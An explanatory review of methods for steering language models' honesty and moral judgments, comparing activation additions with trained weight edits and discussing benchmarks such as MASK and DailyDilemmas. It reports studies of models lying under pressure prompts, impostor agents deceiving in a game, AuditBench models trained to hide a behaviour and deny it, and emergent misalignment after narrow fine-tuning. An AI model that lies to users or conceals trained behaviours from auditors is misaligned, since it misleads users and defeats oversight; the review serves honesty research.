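# Steering honesty and moral judgments in language models: weight edits compared with activation additions

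## What is changed when a model is steered

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on the prompt and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Steering changes a trained model's behaviour by intervening inside the network, without changing the prompt. Researchers have steered models towards a different tone, towards refusing or accepting requests, towards honesty, and towards one answer or the other on moral questions.

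Activation addition adds a vector to the model's intermediate results while it generates text and leaves the weights unchanged. A weight edit changes the weights, often through a small trained add-on, and the model then runs as usual.

### Inside one layer

A model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that changes from layer to layer. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Activations accumulate in the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda, Olsson and colleagues, describes how each block updates the stream. The attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens, read the stream and add their output to it. A second component, the MLP, then does the same with the new total.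 After the last block, a final matrix converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

In simplified form, a layer ends by multiplying an input x by a weight matrix W and adding the result, Wx, to the residual stream. A real transformer block has two such matrices, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the MLP. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), which presents a method for steering honesty by editing these matrices, calls them residual-writers. Every later layer has access to what they add to the stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate in two language models, found that layers write features into a few directions of the stream and that later layers read them. Changing the stream along the right direction at one layer can therefore affect the model's answer.

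Someone can steer the model by adding a vector to the output, which gives Wx + αv, or by changing the matrix, which gives (W + ΔW)x.

In the first formula, v is the steering vector and α is the steering coefficient. The size of α sets the strength of the steering, and its sign sets the direction. A common way to get v is to subtract one set of activations from another. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) give a model pairs of prompts, one telling it to act honest and the other to act dishonest, and record the activations at the last token of each. They subtract one from the other and take the main axis along which the differences vary. This gives one direction per layer, and they add a scaled copy of it at each layer during generation.

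The ΔW in the second formula can require as many numbers as W, which is almost 16.8 million for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, hypothesized that the change a model needs to learn a new task is much simpler, and wrote it as a product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension is the rank. At rank 8, the same matrix needs only 65,536 new numbers. Training freezes W and adjusts only A and B, with B starting at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first. A scaling number s multiplies the product, so the layer computes (W + sBA)x. After training, an engineer can add sBA to W, which makes the edited model as fast as the original, or subtract it again to recover the original.

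A toy example shows how the two differ. Let W double the first of two numbers and leave the second unchanged. Let v = (0, 1) with α = 1. Let A be the row (1, −1), B the column (0, 1) and s = 0.5. The adapter then subtracts the second input number from the first, halves the result, and adds it to the second output.

| Input x | Wx | Wx + v | (W + 0.5BA)x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (6, 1) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |
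| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 4) | (2, 2) |

On the first input nobody could tell the two interventions apart. On the second the vector still adds its 1 and the adapter adds nothing, and on the third the adapter pushes the other way. The vector ignores the input; the adapter responds to it. (The algebra ties the two more closely together than this table suggests.)

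The coefficient also works for adapters. Setting s to zero restores the original model, and a negative s reverses the weight change, though ordinary LoRA training does not guarantee that this produces the opposite behaviour. Clark trains for both directions at once, with a coefficient that takes the values −1, 0 and +1. The same coefficient can be a large intervention in one method and a small one in another. The size also depends on the length of v for an activation addition, and on how large BA grew in training for an adapter. Comparing methods at equal coefficients is therefore unfair unless their effects have been matched.

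### Honesty is not accuracy

The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure when asked plainly, but writes that the rate is below 5% when prompted to act as press officer for a politician who has boasted of ending poverty. The model is being dishonest, because it had the right answer available and gave a different one. A second model that gives 4% in both settings is honest, even though its figure is wrong.

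The poverty figure is a sample fact from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the main test of this distinction. The paper writes B for the model's belief and S for its statement. A model is accurate if B matches the truth, and honest if S matches B. A lie is a statement S that differs from B and is made to get somebody to accept S as true. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that it also answers related questions consistently. This definition avoids most of the argument about machine minds.

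The distinction between honesty and accuracy matters because many tests that developers treated as honesty tests mostly measure factual knowledge, which increases with model size. Across 27 models from 2025 and earlier, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy on MASK (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). An intervention that improved a model's recall of facts could therefore raise its score on a supposed honesty test without making it more honest.

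MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each pairs a proposition that has a known answer with a human-written pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Some prompts test widely documented facts, and others supply the facts and encourage the model to tell the user something else. Some encourage a model to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation. Unless the prompt supplies the facts, the model is then asked about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer is a yes or no. A second language model, acting as judge, converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values.

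A reply under pressure can match the model's belief, contradict it or evade the question, and some models have no stable belief to contradict. Ren and colleagues count neither evasion nor a missing belief as a lie, and their headline score is one minus the share of lies. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of examples and was explicitly honest on 13.9%; the rest was evasion or confusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, lied on 26.6% and was honest on 47.6%. The headline score therefore ranks the Llama model as more honest, even though it gave honest answers far less often. Góral and colleagues report a score of 14.0 for the same Llama model before steering, so they are almost certainly counting honest answers. Anyone comparing two steering results on MASK has to check which measure each one uses.

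The automatic judge also makes mistakes. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, its verdicts matched their labels 86.4% of the time, which is good enough to detect a large gain but unreliable for a gain of a point or two. MASK also tests only for false statements, so a model passes if it says nothing untrue but leaves out the one fact that matters.

### Tests without an answer key

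Moral questions usually have no true answer to compare a model's response with, so the tests record which action the model picks or how it reasons.

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas written by GPT-4, each with two possible actions. Starting from a short everyday action, such as eating food you dislike, GPT-4 wrote a three-sentence dilemma, then a brief story of how each action could turn out badly, then a list of the people affected and the values at stake for them. In the food example, a friend has cooked the dish. Eating it is associated with self-sacrifice and respect for the friend's effort, and declining it with honesty and authenticity. The set covers 301 values and 17 topics, with 80 dilemmas per topic.

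*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) infers a model's values from its choices in dilemmas. In one dilemma, a woman called Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. The values on the side of disclosure include honesty and courage, and those on the other side include privacy and independence. If a model picks disclosure, the paper treats it as implicitly preferring the first group. But disclosure has six value labels, and the choice alone doesn't show which of them mattered. The labels also come from GPT-4, and a person might list different values.

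*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gave 28 models a survey called MoralChoice. It has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better (a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run them over) and 680 in which neither is, such as a terminally ill mother who asks for help to die. Each scenario is labelled with which of ten moral rules the actions break. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reuses the survey, describes the rules as falling under two headings, not doing harm and not violating trust.

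The survey is most useful for steering research because it varies how each question is asked. Scherrer and colleagues put every scenario to a model in six forms, combining three wordings with two orders of the options, then sampled several answers to each form and averaged them. Even in the easy scenarios, some models' answers changed with the wording. Researchers who use a single wording in a steering experiment can mistake this variation for an effect of steering. The easy scenarios also provide a check on the intervention, since one that starts to change those answers has probably damaged the model.

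*MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's moral reasoning, not its verdict. For each of its 1,000 scenarios, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria that good reasoning should meet or avoid, 23,018 in all, with weights from −3 to +3. A model might gain points for noticing a consideration or explaining how two of them interact, and lose points for harmful advice. In 58.6% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the others it must act itself. Many of the advice cases come from *DailyDilemmas*, so the two tests are not independent. A separate set of 150 cases asks for reasoning within one of five ethical theories, including Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. To check that the criteria did not favour one side, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance, so a model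 could reverse its verdict under steering and keep its score.

### Scoring one dilemma

In one *DailyDilemmas* scenario, your longtime best friend Alex is cheating on his girlfriend, who is also a close friend of yours. He has made you promise to keep it secret. Honesty is a reason to tell her, but loyalty to Alex and your promise to him are reasons not to.

Chiu and colleagues simply recorded which action a model chose. Clark wanted a finer measure, and had the model reply with nothing but "My choice: Yes" or "My choice: No" to a proposed action, here telling the girlfriend. Before a model commits to a word it assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and the score is the natural logarithm of the probability of Yes divided by that of No. Zero means an even split, a positive score leans towards telling, and a negative one leans towards keeping the secret. With invented figures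 for an honesty intervention:

| Steering coefficient | P(Yes) | P(No) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −1.61 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.22 |

The unsteered model answers No, which keeps the secret. At +1 the score rises by 0.92 and crosses zero, so the answer flips to Yes. At −1 the score falls by the same amount and the answer stays No. If the score had started at −2, the same rise would also have left the answer at No. The number of flips therefore depends on how many dilemmas started near zero, and two models whose scores moved equally far can have very different flip rates. (In dilemmas where honesty favours No, the sign of the score has to be reversed before averaging.) It is harder to tell whether a flip reflects a change in what the model values or only a greater readiness to say Yes.

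Few items in this benchmark set honesty directly against loyalty. Clark counted 145 items in which honesty conflicts with another value, which was loyalty in 18 of them and self-interest in 52. A result for "honesty" on this benchmark is therefore, to a fair extent, a result about honesty in conflict with self-interest.

### Where researchers disagree

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue for adding to activations, which they treat as a form of adaptation in its own right that is local, easy to undo and leaves the parameters unchanged. Clark argues for changing the weights, because an added vector injects the same offset everywhere, while an edited matrix alters how the layer processes its input. Others doubt that the two methods are distinct. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes weight edits, LoRA and steering vectors as versions of one formula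 with one adjustable multiplier. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives an analytical link between fine-tuning and trainable changes to activations, then trains the two together. If they are right, a difference in results between a vector and an adapter may come from how many parameters each has, or from how each was trained, rather than from where it enters the model.

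## The case for adding vectors to activations

People who favour activation addition argue first that it is more practical than training. To train dishonesty out of a model, a developer has to collect data, run a training job and guess in advance which kinds of dishonesty will appear. A steering vector needs only a few dozen example prompts and no training of the model. Switching the addition off restores the original model exactly, and the developer can use it only when needed.

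*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) adds the argument that correcting activations should work whatever causes a model to misbehave. A model may lie because a prompt tells it to, because somebody fine-tuned it on bad data, or because lying helps it win a game. Prompt filters catch only the first of these, and safety training has to anticipate the threat. In all three cases, though, the model's activations change before its text does, so a correction can be made at that point. Earlier work found that models misaligned by different fine-tuning datasets share similar directions in activation space, so one vector might correct many of them. It also found that safety training mainly governs the first few tokens of a reply, which is a reason to keep correcting until the reply ends.

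Adding vectors to activations adds almost no time to text generation. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Herbster and colleagues measured 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.62 and 61.29 with it. They attribute the difference to measurement noise, but they generated one reply at a time and make no claim about serving many users at once. Most of the work comes earlier, in searching for a good layer and strength on every new model. The best layer for honesty was layer 26 of 80 on Llama and layer 32 of 64 on Qwen3.6-27B, a model from Alibaba. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on models offered only through an API.

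### From prompts to a vector

Herbster and colleagues trace the technique to three works. Turner and colleagues (2023) used activation addition to change a model's behaviour by adding contrast vectors to its activations. Zou and colleagues (2023) controlled a range of safety-relevant behaviours this way in their work on representation engineering. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) formalised how to compute the vector from pairs of contrasting behaviours, in a method called contrastive activation addition.

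The basic method is simple. A researcher writes two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as honesty, runs the model on them, and records the activations at one chosen layer. Subtracting the average activation for the dishonest prompts from the average for the honest ones gives a vector that points from dishonesty towards honesty. Many researchers then scale this vector to length 1, so that the steering coefficient alone sets the strength. During generation, a few lines of code multiply the vector by the coefficient and add it to the activation at that layer, and the later layers use the altered values.

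Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the honest prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1) while the dishonest ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives (3, −1). Scaled to length 1, this vector is about (0.95, −0.32). Adding it with a coefficient of 2 changes a token's activation from (2, 2) to about (3.90, 1.37).

Researchers vary every step. Some read the activation at the last token of the prompt, while others average over a whole reply. Some add the vector at one layer, and others at many. Some replace the mean difference with the main axis of variation, as Góral and colleagues do, or with the direction that best separates the two sets in a fitted classifier. Using the classifier's direction instead of the mean difference often changes little. For honesty on Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues found that the two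 directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. On Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80.

The choice of prompts matters much more, because the vector captures every difference between the two sets. If the honest examples are also longer or more apologetic, adding the vector will also push the model toward longer or more apologetic answers.

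### Spreading the push over many layers

Early work mostly added the vector at a single layer or about equally at many. Góral and colleagues instead varied the strength across layers along a bell curve. The strength at layer ℓ is exp(−(ℓ − μ)²/2σ²), which peaks at layer μ and falls off on both sides at a rate set by σ. They reasoned that the middle and later layers separate abstract properties such as honesty best, so the addition should be strongest there and weak near the input and output. They tested seven open-weight models on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure.

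| Model | No steering | Single layer | Gaussian schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

The schedule raised honesty in all seven models and beat single-layer steering in six. (The paper's conclusion gives five, but its scores show six.) The gain was 14 to 17 points on the Llama and Mistral models and about 7 on the Qwen models. Single-layer steering was more erratic. It gave the best score in the table on Mistral but made two of the Qwen models less honest than they were with no steering.

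The researchers tested whether the shape of the curve mattered by spreading the same total steering strength across layers in other ways on two models. On Llama 3.1 8B, spreading it equally over all layers scored 24.3, splitting it randomly scored 27.6, and spreading it evenly over a band around the best single layer scored 11.9, well below the unsteered 20.8. The order was similar on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the band again did worse than no steering. This is decent evidence that placement matters, but weaker evidence for the bell curve in particular, because the researchers chose the curve's centre and width by grid search and the paper describes no such search for the alternatives. The search also used a quarter of MASK, and the final scores cover the whole benchmark, including that quarter.

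In the same paper, Góral and colleagues compare the vectors with one weight edit, LoRRA, which trains LoRA adapters towards the same honest-versus-dishonest targets used to build the vectors. The adapters reached 28.2 on Llama 3.1 8B and 29.8 on Qwen 2.5 7B, against 38.0 and 33.9 for the schedule. The vectors clearly beat these two adapters, but the researchers tuned the schedule on MASK and don't report doing the same for the adapters. They call the two methods complementary but report no score for a model that uses both.

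### Steering only the tokens that need it

Both methods add the same vector to every token at a given layer, whether or not the token needs it. Clark objects to activation addition for this reason. Herbster and colleagues address the objection by keeping the vector but deciding for each token whether to apply it.

Their vector comes from 50 scenarios. In each, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user speaks) assigns the model a job and tells it about a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about the work. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect, which keeps unrelated differences out of the vector. The model replies to each version, and the researchers average its activations over the reply.

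They then fit a logistic regression classifier to tell the honest averages from the dishonest ones. For an activation e, it computes w·e + b and converts the result into a probability that the reply was honest. The weights w, scaled to length 1, give the steering direction, and the number ρ is a token's position along it. The fit also gives a boundary, m = −b/‖w‖, which is the value of ρ where the probability is 0.5. Tokens below m look dishonest and tokens above it look honest.

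The paper compares three rules:

- Steer-with-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) is ordinary activation addition. It moves every token by α times the distance between the honest and dishonest averages.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) leaves tokens above m alone. It moves every token below m to one fixed target, which lies α standard deviations beyond the honest average.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) also leaves tokens above m alone. It moves a token below m by 2α(m − ρ), so at α = 1 the token lands as far above the boundary as it was below.

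Suppose the honest average is at 4, the dishonest average at −2, the boundary at 1 and the StTP target at 5, with α = 1 for the other two rules.

| Token's position | After SwFC | After StTP | After StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (clearly dishonest) | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.8 (just below the boundary) | 6.8 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 3 (honest) | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The settings used on Llama were much stronger than this. SwFC and StMP worked best at α = 4 and StTP at α = 36. At α = 4, StMP moves a token that starts below the boundary to a point seven times as far above it. StTP's target lies 36 standard deviations past the honest average, measured over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens do. So the selective methods make very large changes to the tokens they select.

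Another language model scored honesty from 0 to 100 on 112 new scenarios of the same kind, counting it as dishonest to leave out the mistake. Llama scored 93 with the honest system prompt and 24 with the dishonest one. With the dishonest prompt, SwFC raised the score to 75, StTP to 77 and StMP to 62, but the text became slightly less coherent. These are best cases, since the researchers chose layers and strengths by their scores on this same test. The honesty also lasted through five-turn conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing for details. The text in those conversations was most repetitive with SwFC and least repetitive with StMP.

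All of these scores come from steering the tokens of both the prompt and the reply. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply, the scores fell to 38, 42 and 42. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the instruction to lie as the model reads it. That is a good defence against a malicious prompt, but it would help less when the prompt doesn't tell the model to lie.

Selectivity was meant to protect the model's other abilities, and with StMP it mostly did. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, unsteered Llama scored 82.2. Under honesty steering, StMP scored 78.9, SwFC lost about 13 points, and StTP lost about 16, falling to 65.8. The second row of the table above explains StTP's result. The boundary is fitted only to separate honest from dishonest replies, so neutral text, such as ordinary exam questions, can fall on either side. On Llama, tokens from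 these questions tended to fall near or below the boundary. StTP moves such tokens all the way to its target, while StMP barely moves them. Neutral tokens did not cause this problem on Qwen, where StTP lost only about 0.6 points.

### One honesty vector in four other settings

The claim that steering works regardless of what causes the misbehaviour must be tested on lies from outside the training scenarios. Herbster and colleagues ran four such tests, all with the same honesty vector.

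On MASK, the share of honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with StTP and 75.5% with StMP. Plain SwFC reached 77.1%, so choosing tokens made little difference to honesty itself. On Qwen3.6-27B all three methods raised the score from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%. The gains on Llama were largest where the test involved well-known facts or facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller where the pressure was to make up statistics. (These percentages shouldn't be set beside the Gaussian schedule's scores. The models are several times larger, and a different judge may have graded them.)

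The second test was a text version of *Among Us*, a game in which impostors hide among a crew and have to lie to win, though nobody explicitly tells them to lie. The researchers steered the two impostors towards honesty and left the crew alone. The crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and 80% with StMP. The researchers left SwFC out of this test to rule out general damage to the model as an explanation for the impostors' losses, and they say that StTP and StMP cause no measurable loss of ability. Their own MMLU results contradict that for StTP on this model. Some of the rise to 95% may therefore come from impostors playing badly, so the 80% with StMP is the safer figure.

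AuditBench tests dishonesty that training has put into the weights. Its models were fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked, and an AI investigator tries to identify that behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, and in slightly fewer, 35% to 39%, with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool. With the new vector, applied through StTP or StMP, it succeeded in 83% to 91%. Herbster and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the selective methods and the new training scenarios, but they report no run that combines the new vector with plain addition, so the two effects can't be separated. Plain addition did about as well as the selective methods on MASK, which suggests that the scenarios may account for most of the improvement.

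In the last test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the share of honest answers on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The honesty vector from the original model raised MASK honesty to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP, well above its level before fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, which suggests that a model can become more honest and still give bad advice.

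In the last two tests, the vector came from the original model and still worked on fine-tuned versions. If that holds generally, a developer could extract an honesty vector once from a trusted model and keep using it on later versions that nobody has fully checked. These two cases are encouraging, but both involved fairly narrow fine-tuning, and a long round of further training might change the direction.

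Honesty steering has not always worked this well. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that it elicited honesty only weakly and that fine-tuning did better, and other work has found that common tests overstate what steering vectors can do. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to better training scenarios and a more careful choice of layer. That explanation is plausible, given how badly AuditBench's original tool did. It also implies that activation steering methods vary widely in quality, so a weak result with one vector is poor evidence of how well another will work.

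### Changing the reasons a model gives

Researchers have tried to shift which considerations a model stresses on moral questions. The shift is often between deontology, which judges an action by duties and rules, and utilitarianism, which judges it by its overall consequences.

*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024) is an early attempt to steer moral judgments. Tlaie objected that activation addition shifts all activations equally, however close they already are to the target, and proposed an alternative called SARA. It uses three prompts: the dilemma, a statement that only duties matter, and a statement that only consequences matter. SARA reduces the activations from all three to a common size and measures how similar the dilemma's activations are to those of each statement. It then multiplies the dilemma's activations by one plus the difference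 between the two similarities, which amplifies or damps them without adding a vector.

Tlaie ran a small test on Gemma-2B, an 18-layer model from Google, using a single dilemma about whether to report a parent who has committed a crime, with five samples for each layer. Two larger language models sorted the answers by ethical school. Steering towards consequences produced more utilitarian reasoning, and steering towards duties produced more talk of duty. The effect was stronger than with activation addition, and the answers drifted less towards the wrong school. But in the paper's example answers, steering changed only the model's reasons, and it recommended reporting the parent every time.

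In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) later worked on a much larger scale. They studied five moral concerns from a psychological theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They assembled about 200 short scenarios of people violating each concern, plus a control set in which people broke only conventions, and computed a mean-difference vector for each concern in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Then they added the vectors to the models' activations while the models answered a standard questionnaire on moral values.

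In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the ratings rose and fell almost in a straight line with the steering strength. This is the smooth, two-way control that proponents of steering vectors hope for, although the researchers chose each model's layer by how well it showed that very pattern. The effect of a given push differed widely between models. Chat training made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer than their untuned versions. It made Llama 3.1 8B over three times easier to steer, and Mistral 7B about twenty times easier. (They measured strength on a relative scale, so these comparisons are fairer than ones at equal coefficients.)

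Yu and colleagues also tried steering with finer-grained directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction, and many have a recognisable meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the care direction split into separate groups of features for physical suffering and emotional distress. The researchers took the ten features closest to each moral vector, added up their directions, and steered with the sum. This moved the questionnaire ratings at least as much as the ordinary vector in 17 of 20 cases. However, a larger shift at the same steering strength doesn't mean the steering is more precise, and the sum of ten features is still a single vector.

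The same vectors also shifted the models' answers about political ideology and general life values. The shifts followed the pattern psychologists find in people, where more concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity is associated with conservatism. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors capture something real. It also means that a developer who steers a model to give authority a little more weight may change its political answers too.

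### A dial with marked settings

Nobody can tell in advance whether a steering coefficient of 2 will have no effect, steer the model as intended or ruin the text. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) wanted a control that would let a user ask for 70% utilitarian and 30% deontological reasoning and get roughly that mix. Their method, Convergent-Divergent Routing, leaves the weights unchanged and works in two stages.

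In the first stage, the researchers look for the parts of the network that utilitarianism and deontology share and the parts specific to each. They test how well each attention head's output predicts moral labels for each theory, and keep the heads that do well on both. Then they search the MLP's thousands of small units for those that align with the model's output direction for the word "utilitarianism" or the word "deontology". To steer towards utilitarianism, they recompute the deontology-specific units as if the shared heads had produced no output, and run the rest of the layer as usual.

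This gate works as a rough switch. Llama-2-7B leaned 62% utilitarian without steering, 84% with the utilitarian setting and 20% with the deontological one. Yi-1.5-6B behaved similarly. Vicuna-7B moved in the wrong direction, from 81% to 61%, when the gate was set to utilitarian, although Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response.

The second stage turns the switch into a dial. Running the model with the gate set each way gives two collections of activations, and a technique borrowed from the analysis of brain recordings extracts one direction for each theory, u for utilitarianism and d for deontology. Let a = d − u, and let the user's weights be α_U and α_D, which sum to 1. Leaving aside a scaling constant that the researchers set to 1, the method requires the activation h to satisfy

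a·h = log(α_D / α_U)

and makes the smallest change that achieves it, which is

Δh = [log(α_D / α_U) − a·h] a / ‖a‖².

For 80% utilitarian, the target is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If a·h is currently 0.5, the method lowers it by 1.89, and if it is already −1.39, the method does nothing. For a 50:50 split the target is zero, which favors neither side. Like StTP, the method moves the activation to a set position instead of adding a fixed amount.

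Yuan and colleagues tested the dial on 495 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum, at eleven settings from 0% to 100% utilitarian. Llama's average result was within five points of the requested percentage at every setting. Vicuna, which also needed the first-stage gate, missed by up to 14 points, and Yi missed by up to 20. When the researchers built the directions from *DailyDilemmas* and tested on 200 of its cases, Llama's result jumped from 22.7% to 53.5% as the requested percentage rose from 40% to 50%.

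They also tried writing the desired percentages into the prompt. On Llama, a request for 60% utilitarian gave 76%, and a request for 40% gave about 10%. Prompting was far less accurate than the activation method in the middle of the range, but it was almost perfect at the two ends, giving 99.97% and 0%. A prompt is apparently enough to make a model reason wholly within one theory, so the case for the activation method rests on the settings in between.

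The percentages are a narrow measure, though. The model had to begin its answer with "From a", and the score compares the probability that the next token starts the word "utilitarianism" with the probability that it starts "deontology". It measures which theory the model names, not which action it recommends. The test is also somewhat circular, because the first stage picks out units by how well they match the output directions for those same two words. An intervention built this way could change the label without changing the reasoning. To check, the researchers asked people to read 100 answers from each of two models and judge whether the justification fitted the theory named. It did in 81% of the answers from Llama and 85% of those from Vicuna, so the reasoning usually changed along with the label.

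## The case for trained adapters and task vectors

A steering vector has a fixed direction, which stays the same even when selective methods choose the tokens it applies to. Training is more flexible because a fine-tuned model can learn, for example, to admit a product's faults when a customer asks about them and still keep another customer's address private. People who favour weight edits argue that honesty and moral judgment depend on context in this way, so they want a method that can adapt the model's response to each input.

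Supporters of weight edits also argue that a developer can still scale the change, reverse it or combine it with another, much as with a steering vector. Training takes more resources at the start, but the edited model then runs on ordinary software.

### Arithmetic with weights

To get a task vector, a researcher subtracts the original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning changes two weights from (5, 2) to (6, 4), the task vector is (1, 2). Adding half of it to the original gives (5.5, 3), and subtracting all of it gives (4, 0). Task arithmetic means editing a model by adding, subtracting and scaling such vectors. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, write the general case as

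W = W₀ + λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + …

where W₀ is the original weights, each T is a task vector and each λ is its coefficient. A LoRA adapter is a task vector in compressed form, since sBA is exactly the difference between the tuned and original weights. Model merging relies on the same arithmetic when it combines several fine-tuned models.

*Personality Vector* (2025) applies task vectors to the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers fine-tune a model for each trait, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and add the difference to other models, scaled by a coefficient that controls how strongly the trait shows.

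Subtracting a task vector is harder than adding one, because the vector contains everything the model learned during fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on toxic text learns to be toxic, but it also learns skills that any text would teach. Damirchi and colleagues found that subtracting the whole toxic vector lowered the model's scores on general knowledge and reasoning. They looked for the part of the vector that other task vectors share, and subtracted only the rest.

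To find the shared part, they take the directions in which each task vector can change a layer's output and project one set onto the other. A direction in both sets is unchanged, while a direction in only one shrinks towards zero. They count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue, which measures how much of the direction remains, is above 0.85. For two task vectors, this means the matching directions are within about 23 degrees of each other. Negating only the unshared part cut toxicity by 47% on ToxiGen, a standard test, and kept general performance.

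A contrastive weight edit handles the same problem by fine-tuning the model twice, towards opposite behaviours, and subtracting one result from the other. Suppose both runs teach the model a skill c, but one adds a behaviour p while the other removes it. The two task vectors are then c + p and c − p, and half their difference is p, the behaviour alone. Subtracting dishonest activations from honest ones works the same way. Real training runs always differ in other ways too, so some unwanted difference remains.

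*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023) is an early example of subtracting part of one adapter from another. It trained an "expert" adapter and an "anti-expert" one to make LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, more truthful or less toxic. It then extracted the part of the anti-expert that represented untruthfulness or toxicity and subtracted a scaled copy of that part from the expert.

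### Honesty against justice and autonomy

*Geometry of Values* (Agarwal and Choudhury, 2026) asks whether task arithmetic can reverse a moral preference a model has learned, such as putting honesty above justice, without training the model on the opposite preference.

The researchers built 12,000 dilemmas, 4,000 for each pair of three values labelled "trustworthiness and honesty", "basic justice" and "respect for autonomy". GPT-4o wrote them from a list of 20 everyday settings, such as family, healthcare and the workplace. Each dilemma has two options that favour different values. The correct answer depends on how the researchers rank the two values. If they rank honesty above justice, for example, the option that favours honesty counts as correct.

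In one example, a teenager finds out that a younger sibling has been lying about finishing homework. The sibling is struggling and fears getting into trouble. The teenager can tell their parents (labeled honesty) or keep the secret (labeled respect for autonomy). But the teenager in the story also wants to be fair, so the second option could just as easily be labeled justice. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the labels and proposed edits to 4,055 of the 12,000 items, and the experiments use the edited version.

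The researchers also translated every dilemma into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese with Google Translate. To check the synthetic data, six colleagues wrote 60 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of values.

Agarwal and Choudhury fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 3,200 dilemmas per pair. They attached LoRA adapters to three matrices in each attention block, using rank 4 for the smaller model and rank 16 for the larger. Those matrices determine which earlier tokens a head attends to and what information it takes from them, so training can change how the model processes a dilemma before it answers. The prompts did not include which value to prefer, so the models had to learn it from the answers.

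Before fine-tuning, both models answered almost at random and mostly picked whichever option came first. Afterwards, they chose the preferred value in more than 98% of new dilemmas written by GPT-4o and more than 90% of those written by humans. The result on human-written dilemmas matters more, because a model could do well on GPT-4o's dilemmas by learning how GPT-4o phrases an honest option. However, the human-written sample is small, with 60 dilemmas in total and 20 per preference.

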